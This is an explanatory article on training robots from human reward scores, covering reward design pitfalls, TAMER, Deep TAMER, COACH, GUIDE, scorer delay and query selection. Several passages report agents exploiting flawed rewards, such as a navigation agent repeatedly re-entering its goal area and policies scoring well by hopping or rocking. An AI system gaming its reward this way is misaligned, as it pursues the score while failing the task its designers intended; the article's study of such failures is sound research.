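# Training a Robot by Scoring Its Behaviour: Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward Labels

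## The training loop and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts comes to favour actions that receive higher rewards. Usually an engineer writes the formula that produces the reward. In training from human reward labels, a person instead watches the robot and scores what it did. A model learns to predict those scores, and the robot then practises using the predicted scores as its reward.

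A wheeled robot has to cross a room to a charging dock, with a pillar in the way. Almost anybody can tell a good crossing from a bad one, but writing a formula that does so is harder. A first attempt might give 10 points for reaching the dock, deduct 10 for touching the pillar, and deduct a little for every time step so that the robot keeps moving. This reward includes no penalty for passing within a millimetre of the pillar instead of half a metre away. Since the shortest route loses the fewest points, the robot should learn to pass as close to the pillar as it can without touching it.

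Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, found this behaviour in a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars it could not sense. The arm cleared the pillars by an average of 9.6 mm when trained without a reward term that penalised closeness, and by 47.9 mm when trained with one. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 55 mm, the arm trained without the closeness term reached its goal without a collision in 9.5% of attempts, and the arm trained with it did so in 89.4%. Raising the penalty for collisions, the obvious fix, did little. Clearance was 9.9 mm at 25 times the original penalty and 17.3 mm at 50 times, where it also varied a good deal between training runs. The closeness term lengthened the path by about 19%, and it requires the engineer to choose the width of the margin.

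Penalties can make a robot too cautious. In *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a penalty for driving near the edge of a racetrack made a wheeled robot keep away from walls and lap slowly. A simpler reward for speed worked in simulation but made the real robot zig-zag. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a heavy collision penalty may also limit exploration, and in the worst case the robot learns to stay where it is.

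Other formulas contain loopholes. One navigation agent described in *OVRL-V2* (2023) collected reward for turning to face its goal, so it repeatedly entered and left the goal area instead of finishing. Even the sign of a single term can matter. In *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), a simulated TurtleBot (a small wheeled research robot) reached its goal in 96.9% of attempts when each step reduced its reward, and in 67.9% under a formula that could add reward for each step. The second rate was probably lower because the robot could collect reward by driving around as well as by arriving.

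Experts make these mistakes too. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) compared an imaginary car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. If a reward function gives one point per kilometre and deducts three for a crash, a car that crashes five kilometres into a ten-kilometre trip scores two points and a parked car scores zero. Seven of the nine published reward functions they could check this way scored the crash higher than staying parked. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their reward functions by trial and error.

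Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, reports that the rewards they write typically far surpass human-written ones. That weakens the case for scoring by hand but does not remove it. Of 67 trained policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. The study is small, but two simple scripts written for it also earned comparable reward, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place. A better search over reward formulas would not have exposed the fault, because the benchmark's reward, used to judge the results, was itself wrong.

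### Terms and symbols

At each time step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$. For the wheeled robot this might be its position, heading and speed, and the distance to the pillar. It takes an action $a_t$, such as a speed and a steering angle. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing an action from what the robot observes, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. One attempt at the task, from the starting position until the robot docks or runs out of time, is an episode. The states and actions of an episode, in order, make up its trajectory:

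$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T, a_T)$$

The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 1$ they count in full, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return, written $J(\pi)$.

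When a person does the scoring, nobody has the function $r$. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the learned estimate of it, and add that a true reward might not exist where people's judgements are subjective and inconsistent. The estimate $\hat r$ is the reward model. A score, written $h$, applies to one behaviour that the scorer watched, whereas $\hat r$ gives a number for any behaviour. Using $\hat r$ on behaviour unlike anything the scorer has seen is extrapolation, which is the source of most of the method's savings and many of its failures.

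### The five steps

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes training as a cycle in which the robot trains by itself, shows the result, receives a number, and retrains. Round $k$ of this cycle starts with policy $\pi_k$ and has five steps.

1. The robot acts. The policy $\pi_k$ and some starting positions go in. Recorded trajectories come out, usually with video, since a person judges pictures more easily than lists of coordinates.
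2. The scorer scores. A selection of the recorded behaviour goes in; each item put before the scorer is a query. Each query comes out with a score $h$ attached. The scale can be coarse: Habibian and colleagues give the example of 0 for hitting an obstacle and 1 for completing the task, while Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train from grades such as "bad", "neutral" and "good".
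3. A program fits the reward model. The scored behaviour goes in, normally including that of earlier rounds. The function $\hat r_k$ comes out, adjusted so that its predictions agree with the scores as well as possible.
4. The robot retrains. It starts from $\pi_k$, or from scratch, and practises in a simulator or a real room while $\hat r_k$ supplies the reward. A new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ comes out.
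5. The robot shows the new policy. Fresh episodes under $\pi_{k+1}$ go before the scorer, who either accepts the result or starts another round with those episodes as the new material.

The review's example of this cycle is Deep TAMER, which fits only loosely because a person scored the agent's play in an Atari bowling game live, without separate rounds.

Steps 3 and 4 could be combined, so that the scores change the policy directly. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give several reasons for keeping them separate. Fitting $\hat r$ is an ordinary prediction problem, so the standard tools apply. An engineer can test the reward model before any robot trains on it. The robot can also learn from episodes that nobody scored, so the scorer does not have to watch it practise.

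### When to ask for a score

A score grades one behaviour on its own. A comparison records which of two behaviours is better, but not by how much. In a demonstration, the person performs the task by steering the robot or moving its arm, and the robot learns from the example. In a correction, the person steps in while the robot is moving and supplies the action it should have taken at that point.

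Scoring suits tasks that a person can judge but cannot perform or write down as a formula. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) recommend it where expert demonstrations are difficult or impossible to get. A robot that copies demonstrations has trouble outperforming its teacher, but the trainers in *Deep TAMER* often produced an agent that bowled better than they did.

The wheeled robot is a borderline case for scoring. Anyone with a joystick can drive it round a pillar, so a handful of demonstrations might well be a quicker way to teach it just to reach the dock. The argument for scoring is stronger when the question is how the robot should drive, such as how much room to leave or whether to slow down near people. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Somebody who cuts corners with a joystick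 may still mark a robot down for doing so. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) lists robot path planning as a next test for its rating-based method, for cases where a complete formula is hard to write by hand.

The person must be able to judge the behaviour, which is harder than it sounds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared people's ratings of task completion, made from video, with benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.78 for a robot arm doing simple manipulation tasks and 0.36 for simulated robots assisting a patient, where much of what matters is hard to see. One policy earned a good benchmark score for scratching a patient's itch, although at one moment it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Video usually shows whether a robot touched a pillar, but it may not show whether the robot braked hard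 enough to spill a drink.

### What the scorer learns from watching

Besides collecting scores, the display shows the scorer what the robot has learned, a use that Habibian and colleagues stress. They call this implicit communication and say it is mostly a side effect, since the designers of these systems were usually after efficient learning. For example, the scorer of the wheeled robot might see it swerve round the pillar in every episode and then stop short of the dock. Without seeing any numbers on a screen, the scorer can tell that the robot has learned avoidance but not docking, and can concentrate the next scores on docking.

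A well-chosen display can also show a person which parts of a task the robot is still unsure about. In the review's example, a robot arm learning to assemble a chair shows two motions, one carrying a chair leg towards the table and one carrying it away. A person who sees both can infer that the arm is still uncertain where the leg goes. If both motions begin with the same confident grasp, the person also learns that the grasping needs no more attention.

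How much this helps is less certain. The review ends with a user study in which feedback about the robot's learning improved the interaction, but the participants taught by demonstration, guiding an arm by hand and receiving signals through dedicated interfaces. The result therefore supports the general idea more than scoring in particular. A few episodes also reveal only part of a policy. Someone who has watched the robot pass the pillar on the left five times still doesn't know what it does when a chair blocks that side.

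Watching the robot also changes how people score it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) bases its training method on the finding that people's feedback depends on the policy the robot is following. A clumsy crossing that ends at the dock may get a high score in round one and a lower one in round five, after the scorer has seen better. A reward model that treats both scores as measurements of the same fixed quantity will fit neither properly.

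The first of two practical objections that Habibian and colleagues raise is that people find it hard to rate behaviour consistently on an absolute scale, such as one from 0 to 1. They describe an alternative in which the scorer sees two behaviours and says which is better. This removes the need for a scale but doesn't record how much better one behaviour is than the other.

The second objection is that training becomes too slow for practical use if a person must supply a reward at every turn of the learning process. Hao's arm trained for 150,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so it went through at least 1,500 episodes. A person who spent ten seconds scoring each episode would need more than four hours for a single training run on a fairly simple task. The reward model removes most of that work, because the scorer needs to see only a fraction of the episodes. Some systems reduce it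 further by asking for a score only when the robot is uncertain.

The idea is older than the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which came into use around 2021. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) traces it to Cobot, a 2001 software agent whose reward function many users created together. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who also co-wrote the driving study, introduced TAMER, in which a person scores the agent live. Two groups, led by Akrour and by Cheng, independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published the work that later papers most often cite as the start of the modern method.

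## Scoring live while the robot acts

A person can score the wheeled robot during or after a crossing. In live scoring, the person presses a button while the robot moves, and each press applies to the last few seconds of behaviour. In episode scoring, the person watches the whole crossing and then gives it one number. Live scores come quickly and can single out one movement. But a button press doesn't show which movement the person meant, and the robot is already doing something else by the time the person presses it.

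Broekens points out in *Robot Learning from Feedback* that reinforcement learning usually has a learning phase and then a performing phase, whereas people keep giving feedback for as long as they are watching. A robot scored live therefore has to learn from each score while it carries on with the task.

### TAMER

TAMER is short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2008) tried it on Tetris in *TAMER*, before the 2009 paper that is usually cited for it. Their agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, and learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a human trainer.

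*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, spells out the two assumptions about people that the method rests on. The first is that someone who scores a movement has already considered where it will lead, so the score is a full judgement of that movement. The second is that the score is late only by the time the person needs to form the judgement and press the button.

If both assumptions hold, the robot's problem becomes much easier. A scorer who presses "good" as the robot starts to turn left has already taken the rest of the route into account, so the robot doesn't have to work out whether turning left leads to the dock. Write $H(s,a)$ for the score the person would give to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat H(s,a)$ for the robot's prediction of it. The robot takes the action with the highest prediction:

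$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s, a')$$

A program credits each incoming score to recent states and actions, fits $\hat H$ to the credited scores, and uses $\hat H$ to pick the next action. The robot does not plan ahead, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. It usually doesn't explore on purpose either, because the trainer can punish a bad habit until the robot tries something else.

This leaves more work for the scorer, who has to indicate the right action in every situation, whereas a robot that planned ahead could learn a good deal from one high score for reaching the dock. The scores can instead be treated as ordinary rewards and added up over time, but according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, this often led to loops in earlier work. A robot praised for every turn towards the dock can collect more praise by turning away and back again, like the navigation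 agent that kept re-entering its goal area.

In 2013 Knox, Stone and Breazeal tried TAMER on Nexi, a social robot with a wheeled base. The trainer moved an object around the floor, and Nexi received its distance from the object and the angle to it. Every 1.5 to 2.5 seconds it chose to turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. The trainer scored it with a presentation remote, using one button for +1 and another for −1, and each press counted towards what Nexi had done between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. To predict the score of an action, the program averaged the scores from the most similar past situations, and pulled the average towards zero when those situations were not very similar. Without this adjustment, a few early punishments could have made Nexi avoid an action permanently.

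| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Drive up to the object and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Stop about two feet from the object | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn its back on the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is in front of it | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repelled it from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

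Nexi learned all five behaviours, but the times do not show which were harder. The trainer taught "go to" first, and had better equipment, a better strategy and an extra half day of practice for the other four. The only trainer was the first author, so it is hard to say how well an ordinary owner would have done.

In nearly all of the failed sessions, the trainer was scoring something other than what the program had recorded. Nexi took a moment to start moving after it chose a new action, so the program could apply the trainer's press to the wrong action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal made each action last long enough for the trainer to see it. The most common failure occurred when the object left the range of the tracking cameras. Nexi kept reacting to the object's last known position, while the trainer scored it against the real one. The researchers added an alarm for this. A person scoring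 the wheeled robot could make the same mistake by punishing it for driving at a pillar that its sensors had not detected.

### Deep TAMER

Two numbers were enough to describe Nexi's situation, but a robot that sees through a camera has tens of thousands. In Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues replaced TAMER's simple prediction model with a neural network that could work from images. Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one piece of behaviour and one score $h$, the loss is

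$$\ell = w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

The squared bracket measures how far the prediction is from the score. The weight $w$ is the probability that the score was about this piece of behaviour, which began at time $t^s$ and ended at $t^e$, given that the score came at $t^f$. To calculate it, the designer assumes a probability distribution for the scorer's delay $D$. The weight is then the chance that $D$ lies between the time since the behaviour ended and the time since it began:

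$$w = P\big(t^f - t^e \le D \le t^f - t^s\big)$$

Suppose that every delay between 0.28 and 4 seconds is equally likely, which is the assumption Warnell and colleagues give in their comparison of delay distributions. (Their description of the method starts the window at 0.2 seconds, which makes little difference.) The window is 3.72 seconds long. The game they used ran at about 20 frames a second, so one frame lasts 0.05 seconds, and a frame wholly inside the window weighs

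$$w = \frac{0.05}{3.72} \approx 0.013$$

Some 74 frames therefore share one score, and most of them may show behaviour unrelated to it. At half a metre per second, the wheeled robot would cover 1.86 metres in that window. If the scorer presses "bad" as the robot scrapes the pillar, the score also penalises the good driving just before it. More scores should correct this over time, because good driving also comes before good passes, whereas scraping the pillar does not.

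TAMER's loss compares the score with a weighted sum of predictions for the whole window, while Deep TAMER's newer loss compares it with the prediction for each frame separately. Warnell and colleagues suspected that the newer loss was closer to what scorers mean, but they did not test the change on its own.

A neural network normally needs far more data than one person can supply in a quarter of an hour. One way Warnell and colleagues dealt with this was to train an autoencoder before any scoring, using images from an agent acting at random. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other reconstructs it. The compressing network, the encoder, learned to turn two game screens, 51,200 numbers in all, into 100 numbers that kept most of the information. They then froze the encoder and used the scores to train only a small network on top of it.

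They also kept every score, together with the frames in its window, in a feedback replay buffer. The program updated $\hat H$ whenever a new score came in, so that the trainer saw an immediate effect. It also updated $\hat H$ every 10 time steps with old scores from the buffer. Trainers gave a score about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network learned about four times from new scores and ten times from stored ones.

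The test was the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it curve once. Nine people each played two games, practised scoring for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 scores. On average, the agents passed their trainers' level of play after 7 minutes. By the end, six of the nine agents bowled better than their trainers, and the average agent bowled better than a professional game tester. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and neither did the original TAMER, whose linear model could not extract useful information from the screen.

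Warnell and colleagues also compared the flat window with a gamma distribution from the earlier TAMER work, which puts most of its weight on delays under a second. Eight people trained agents with the gamma distribution, and those agents did worse than the ones trained with the flat window, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell and so gave their scores 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. If the gamma distribution's two parameters, 2.0 and 0.28, are its shape and scale, it puts less than 1% of its weight on delays longer than 2 seconds, while the flat window puts 54% there.

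That explanation also counts against TAMER's second assumption. These scorers were waiting for the result of a movement instead of reacting to it as fast as they could, and how long the result takes depends on the task.

The evidence for Deep TAMER here comes from one video game, Bowling, rather than a robot. Bowling also suits the method unusually well because it has only four actions and a result that is easy to see within seconds.

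Deep TAMER's agent learns as the scores come in, with no separate round of solo training in which it maximises a return, so it is a poor example of the round-by-round cycle for which Habibian and colleagues cite it. The Bowling trainers also scored whenever they liked, yet the review groups Deep TAMER with methods that reduce the person's work by choosing queries carefully or asking only when the agent is uncertain.

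### COACH and scores that depend on the policy

TAMER and Deep TAMER both assume a fixed function $H(s,a)$, so the same action in the same state always deserves the same score. The experiment that motivated COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, is evidence against this assumption.

Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a goal as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After each step they set a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). Participants read that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and a script made it behave that way for two episodes. In the third episode every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but isn't the shortest.

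The first step of that third episode was therefore the same for everybody. Participants who had previously seen a bad dog gave this step a mean score of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. Only the bad-dog group's scores differed significantly from the others, and on average that group rewarded a step that the other two punished.

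COACH's answer is to read a score as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the policy usually does:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onwards. Suppose the wheeled robot is facing the pillar, and driving straight on would bring a return of 0, squeezing past 6, and swinging wide 10. A robot that almost always drives straight on has a $V^{\pi}$ of about 0, so squeezing past has an advantage of about +6. Once the robot has learned to swing wide, $V^{\pi}$ is about 10 and squeezing past has an advantage of about −4. Meanwhile, the advantage of swinging wide falls from about +10 to about 0. This might explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on, although they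 may just be getting tired.

The dog experiment only partly fits this reading. If a dog always takes the alright route, its first step has an advantage of zero, yet participants punished it harder than any other. Perhaps they were annoyed that two episodes of training had changed nothing. The experiment is good evidence that scores depend on the policy, but much weaker evidence that they equal advantages.

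If a score $h$ is an advantage, it can change the policy directly. With $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for the size of each change, the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In COACH, a positive score makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative score makes it less likely. COACH has no model of the scorer, so it receives no more scores once the trainer leaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes COACH from TAMER and Deep TAMER, in which the predicted score replaces the reward. In COACH, the score only guides the policy's update.

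COACH handles delay by crediting each score to what the robot was doing a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of older actions, called an eligibility trace, so that a score affects those actions too. On the TurtleBot described below, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the trainer's choice of button set both the score and how quickly the trace faded. The trace fell to about 21% after one second for scores of +1 and −1, but was still at 83% after a minute for a score of +4.

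The TurtleBot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it, in under two minutes each, including checking. Preparation explains some of this speed, because one of COACH's developers did all the training and the researchers had built the image features by hand for the two objects used, the ball and a cylinder. Two of the behaviours combined simpler ones. For example, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and rewarded the whole trip with a +4. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simple behaviours.

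TAMER could also lose behaviour it had learned. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still in front of the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a high score, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single reward was lower than the earlier total, so TAMER reduced its estimate of the value of staying still to below that of driving forward. This cannot happen under COACH, because any positive score strengthens the action.

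COACH may have the opposite problem. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) predicted that a policy would be hard to correct once it had nearly settled, because the gradient in the update rule shrinks. With a standard softmax policy, which turns a preference for each action into a probability, a score changes the chosen action's preference in proportion to $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$. A punishment therefore lowers that preference fifty times as much when the action's probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.99. Najar and colleagues left the comparison for later work. The TurtleBot experiment doesn't test the prediction either, because it used a variant that changes the preferences directly.

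COACH's convergence guarantee is also narrower than its name suggests. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges when every score exactly equals the advantage. A person would have to know the robot's policy and all its consequences to give such scores, but can only guess at these by watching the robot.

### GUIDE and its successors

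Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, went back to treating scores as rewards. Their scorers do not press buttons. They hover a mouse over a window, and its position gives a score between −1 and 1 at every step. GUIDE adds this score to whatever reward the task already provides:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{task}}$$

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the return, so the agent plans ahead, which could bring back the loops that TAMER avoids. But in two of the three test games, the task deducts one point per step, so an agent that loops to collect praise can at best break even.

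While the person is scoring, a second network learns to predict the scores from the agent's situation and action. When the person stops, this network provides the scores and training continues.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithms or the games, whereas earlier studies often had fewer than ten trainers, some of whom were the designers. Each person scored for 10 minutes, and the stand-in network then scored for another 10. In a maze game called Find Treasure and a one-on-one game of hide-and-seek, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human scores. Their average success rate across all 50 scorers was also up to 40 percentage points higher than that of a modernised Deep TAMER. On a version of Bowling, the methods performed about equally well.

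GUIDE differed from Deep TAMER in using a continuous scale, handling delay differently and having access to the task's own reward, so their comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. The comparison with the unscored algorithm is easier to interpret. Part of GUIDE's gain over that algorithm probably came from exploration, since after two minutes of scoring its agents already searched the maze more efficiently. The unscored agents explored about as well by the end.

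The problem found in COACH's experiment also affects the stand-in network. If people change their standards as the agent improves, the network has to learn from contradictory scores. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for such contradictions in the data from GUIDE's 50 scorers. They picked out clips that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 time steps apart, and found that the same person had often given them very different scores. The pattern was less obvious in Bowling, where the screen changes little.

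Their solution is to compare a person's scores only with other scores from the same few seconds. They take 10 consecutive scored clips, which cover 5 seconds, and turn them into 45 pairs. In each pair the clip with the higher score is preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, which counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from these comparisons. This seems sensible if scores are relative to the current policy, because the policy hardly changes in 5 seconds. But it makes timing more important. The clips are half a second apart, so if the assumed delay is wrong by one second, each score is attached to a clip two places from the right one.

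With the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, the method beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen then averaged the votes of the 50 people's reward models on each pair of clips and used the result as the label. Voting gave the best results in every game, and in the two maze games it beat a reward that experts had designed by hand. This is promising for a company training one robot for many customers, but the owner of a single robot is unlikely to have 49 other scorers and may not want the robot trained on their preferences.

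Some researchers are trying to collect live scores without asking the person to do anything. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used a decoder to estimate the probability $p$ of this response. They gave the robot a reward of $1 - p$, plus rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Their simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded 39% of the time. An arm with a detailed hand-written reward reached 54%, and an arm that got only the success rewards and collision penalties never succeeded.

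However, Kim and colleagues replayed brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes, so nobody was watching this arm. Their result suggests that a robot can learn from a noisy error signal, since the decoder was right about 70 to 90% of the time for most people. It doesn't show whether a person's brain would produce an error signal when an arm passes too close to a cereal box. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a related study with 12 separately trained decoders, found that small to moderate weights on the brain signal worked best.

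### How late is a score?

All of these systems except the brain-signal ones depend on a guess about the scorer's delay, and the guesses differ widely.

| System | Assumed delay |
|---|---|
| TAMER on Nexi | Anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds |
| Deep TAMER on Bowling | Anywhere from 0.28 to 4 seconds |
| COACH on the TurtleBot | 0.2 seconds, plus a fading trace |
| Deep COACH | Just over 1 second |
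| GUIDE on Bowling | 2 seconds |
| GUIDE on the maze games | 1 second |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, and warns that the right delay depends on both the trainer and the task. GUIDE used the same delay values for all 50 participants, taken from preliminary trials in which its authors did the scoring. Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant delay is reasonable when the person scores continuously. That may be true on average, but the delay changes when the person looks away for two seconds.

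Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied a related problem in which a person takes over the controls when a robot goes wrong. They found that the robot learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones, because it learned to escape a crash but not to avoid the drift that led to it. They also expect delays to grow as the robot improves, since people start to trust it to recover from small errors. To correct for the delay, they ask the person afterwards roughly how late each takeover was. A program then compares stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that did not, and learns which actions led to the takeovers. This reduced crashes in simulated driving. The same approach might work for late scores, but they did not test it.

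### Live or episode scoring

Live scoring is the better choice when a person can see within a second or two whether a movement was good and the robot is slow enough to follow. It produces far more scores, since the Bowling trainers gave about 1,000 in 15 minutes, whereas a person who needs ten seconds for each finished episode would give 90. It also works without a simulator, which matters for someone teaching a robot a habit at home. Warnell and colleagues contrast this with the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, which needed on the order of 10 million simulated steps while the person was giving feedback.

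Live scoring limits training to the speed at which a person can watch. At 20 steps a second, a training run as long as the one for Hao's arm would take more than two hours of continuous attention. A simulator could run the same steps much faster, with many copies of the robot at once, but nobody could score them live.

Episode scoring fits that kind of training, because the person sees only a selection of the results. It is also better when the quality of a behaviour shows only at the end, or when several people need to score the same thing. A scorer can replay a recording, slow it down or go back to it after seeing others. Each score is recorded for a specific episode, so no one has to guess the delay between a behaviour and its score, but fitting the reward model still involves working out which part of the episode earned the score.

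Live scoring would be a quick way to stop the wheeled robot from driving straight at the pillar. Once the robot has reached the dock, the scorer can more easily judge whether it left enough room overall and whether the detour was worth the extra time.

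## Choosing which behaviours to show

At ten seconds an episode, a person can score 180 episodes in half an hour. That is at most 12% of the episodes in one of Hao's training runs, so someone has to choose which 180 to show.

A program usually chooses which behaviours to show by ranking the candidates with a formula called an acquisition function. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, most systems choose among episodes that the robot produced while training, and most of the formulas measure how uncertain the reward model is. A good formula may also need to account for how easy a behaviour is to judge and how much the chosen behaviours differ.

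The table lists the main options, with an example of each for the wheeled robot.

| What to show | Example | What the reward model can learn | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy's latest episodes | This morning's crossings | How to score what the robot does now | Many near-duplicates, and nothing about places the robot never goes |
| Episodes with uncertain predictions | A pass 30 cm from the pillar | Where the line between good and bad lies | Several reward models to train, and borderline cases for the scorer |
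| Episodes with the highest predictions | A stop just short of the dock | Whether the high predictions are right | Few examples of failure |
| Episodes with the lowest predictions | A collision | What failure looks like | A real robot has to fail first |
| Novel episodes | A crossing in reverse | Something about unfamiliar behaviour | Many have little to do with the task |
| Synthetic clips | A computer-generated approach from another door | How to score behaviour that no robot has performed | Needs a model of how the robot moves, and the clip may look wrong |

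### Recent or uncertain episodes

Most systems measure uncertainty with an ensemble of several reward models fitted to the same scores. If the models' predictions for an episode differ widely, the existing scores do not determine how good it is, so scoring it should help.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this rule for comparisons. Each model in the ensemble predicted which of two short clips a person would prefer, and people then judged the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

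Later evidence on whether selection beats random choice is mixed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found in *B-Pref* that uncertainty rules beat random selection on a simulated four-legged robot, while rules that spread the queries evenly over the available behaviour did not. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each compared 100 pairs of clips from a maze task. When 15 pairs were drawn from all their answers, random pairs led to a return of 122.5 and pairs with high disagreement to 122.6. The true reward led to 134.6. The paper suggests that selection matters more when there are more pairs to choose from. But in *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed brought only a modest gain, and the length of the clips mattered more.

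All of these experiments used comparisons, so they are indirect evidence about scores. Still, they suggest that someone who can score only a few episodes loses little by starting with random ones.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hu, Li and colleagues offer one explanation for the small gains. They trained an agent to cross an empty square to a goal and recorded where its current policy took it. Random selection and the disagreement rule both often picked clips from elsewhere in the square. Answers about those clips may have improved the reward model overall, but they had little effect on what the agent learned next.

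Hu and colleagues therefore chose queries only from the most recent episodes. This is easy, since the program only has to discard old candidates sooner. Agents learned faster in the square and in standard simulated robot tasks. When the researchers instead drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole training history, results on walking and running tasks got worse.

A later comparison by Kharyal and colleagues was less favourable to this method, which uses recent episodes. They tested it against PEBBLE, an older method that selects by uncertainty, on six simulated tasks. Its final return was higher than PEBBLE's in three tasks and lower in the other three, with wide variation between runs.

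Recent episodes can also leave out part of the room. If the wheeled robot always starts on the same side, its latest crossings contain no information about the other side, however many a person scores.

### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, filled this gap by generating clips of behaviour that never happened. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), first learns how the world responds to actions, then searches for imaginary trajectories that would be useful to score.

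The first part is a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Reddy and colleagues fitted it to episodes of random actions, without a scorer. It gives every possible trajectory a probability:

$$p_\phi(\tau) \propto p_\phi(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $p_\phi(s_1)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_1$. A trajectory in which the robot jumps through a wall gets a very low probability, because the random episodes contain nothing like it.

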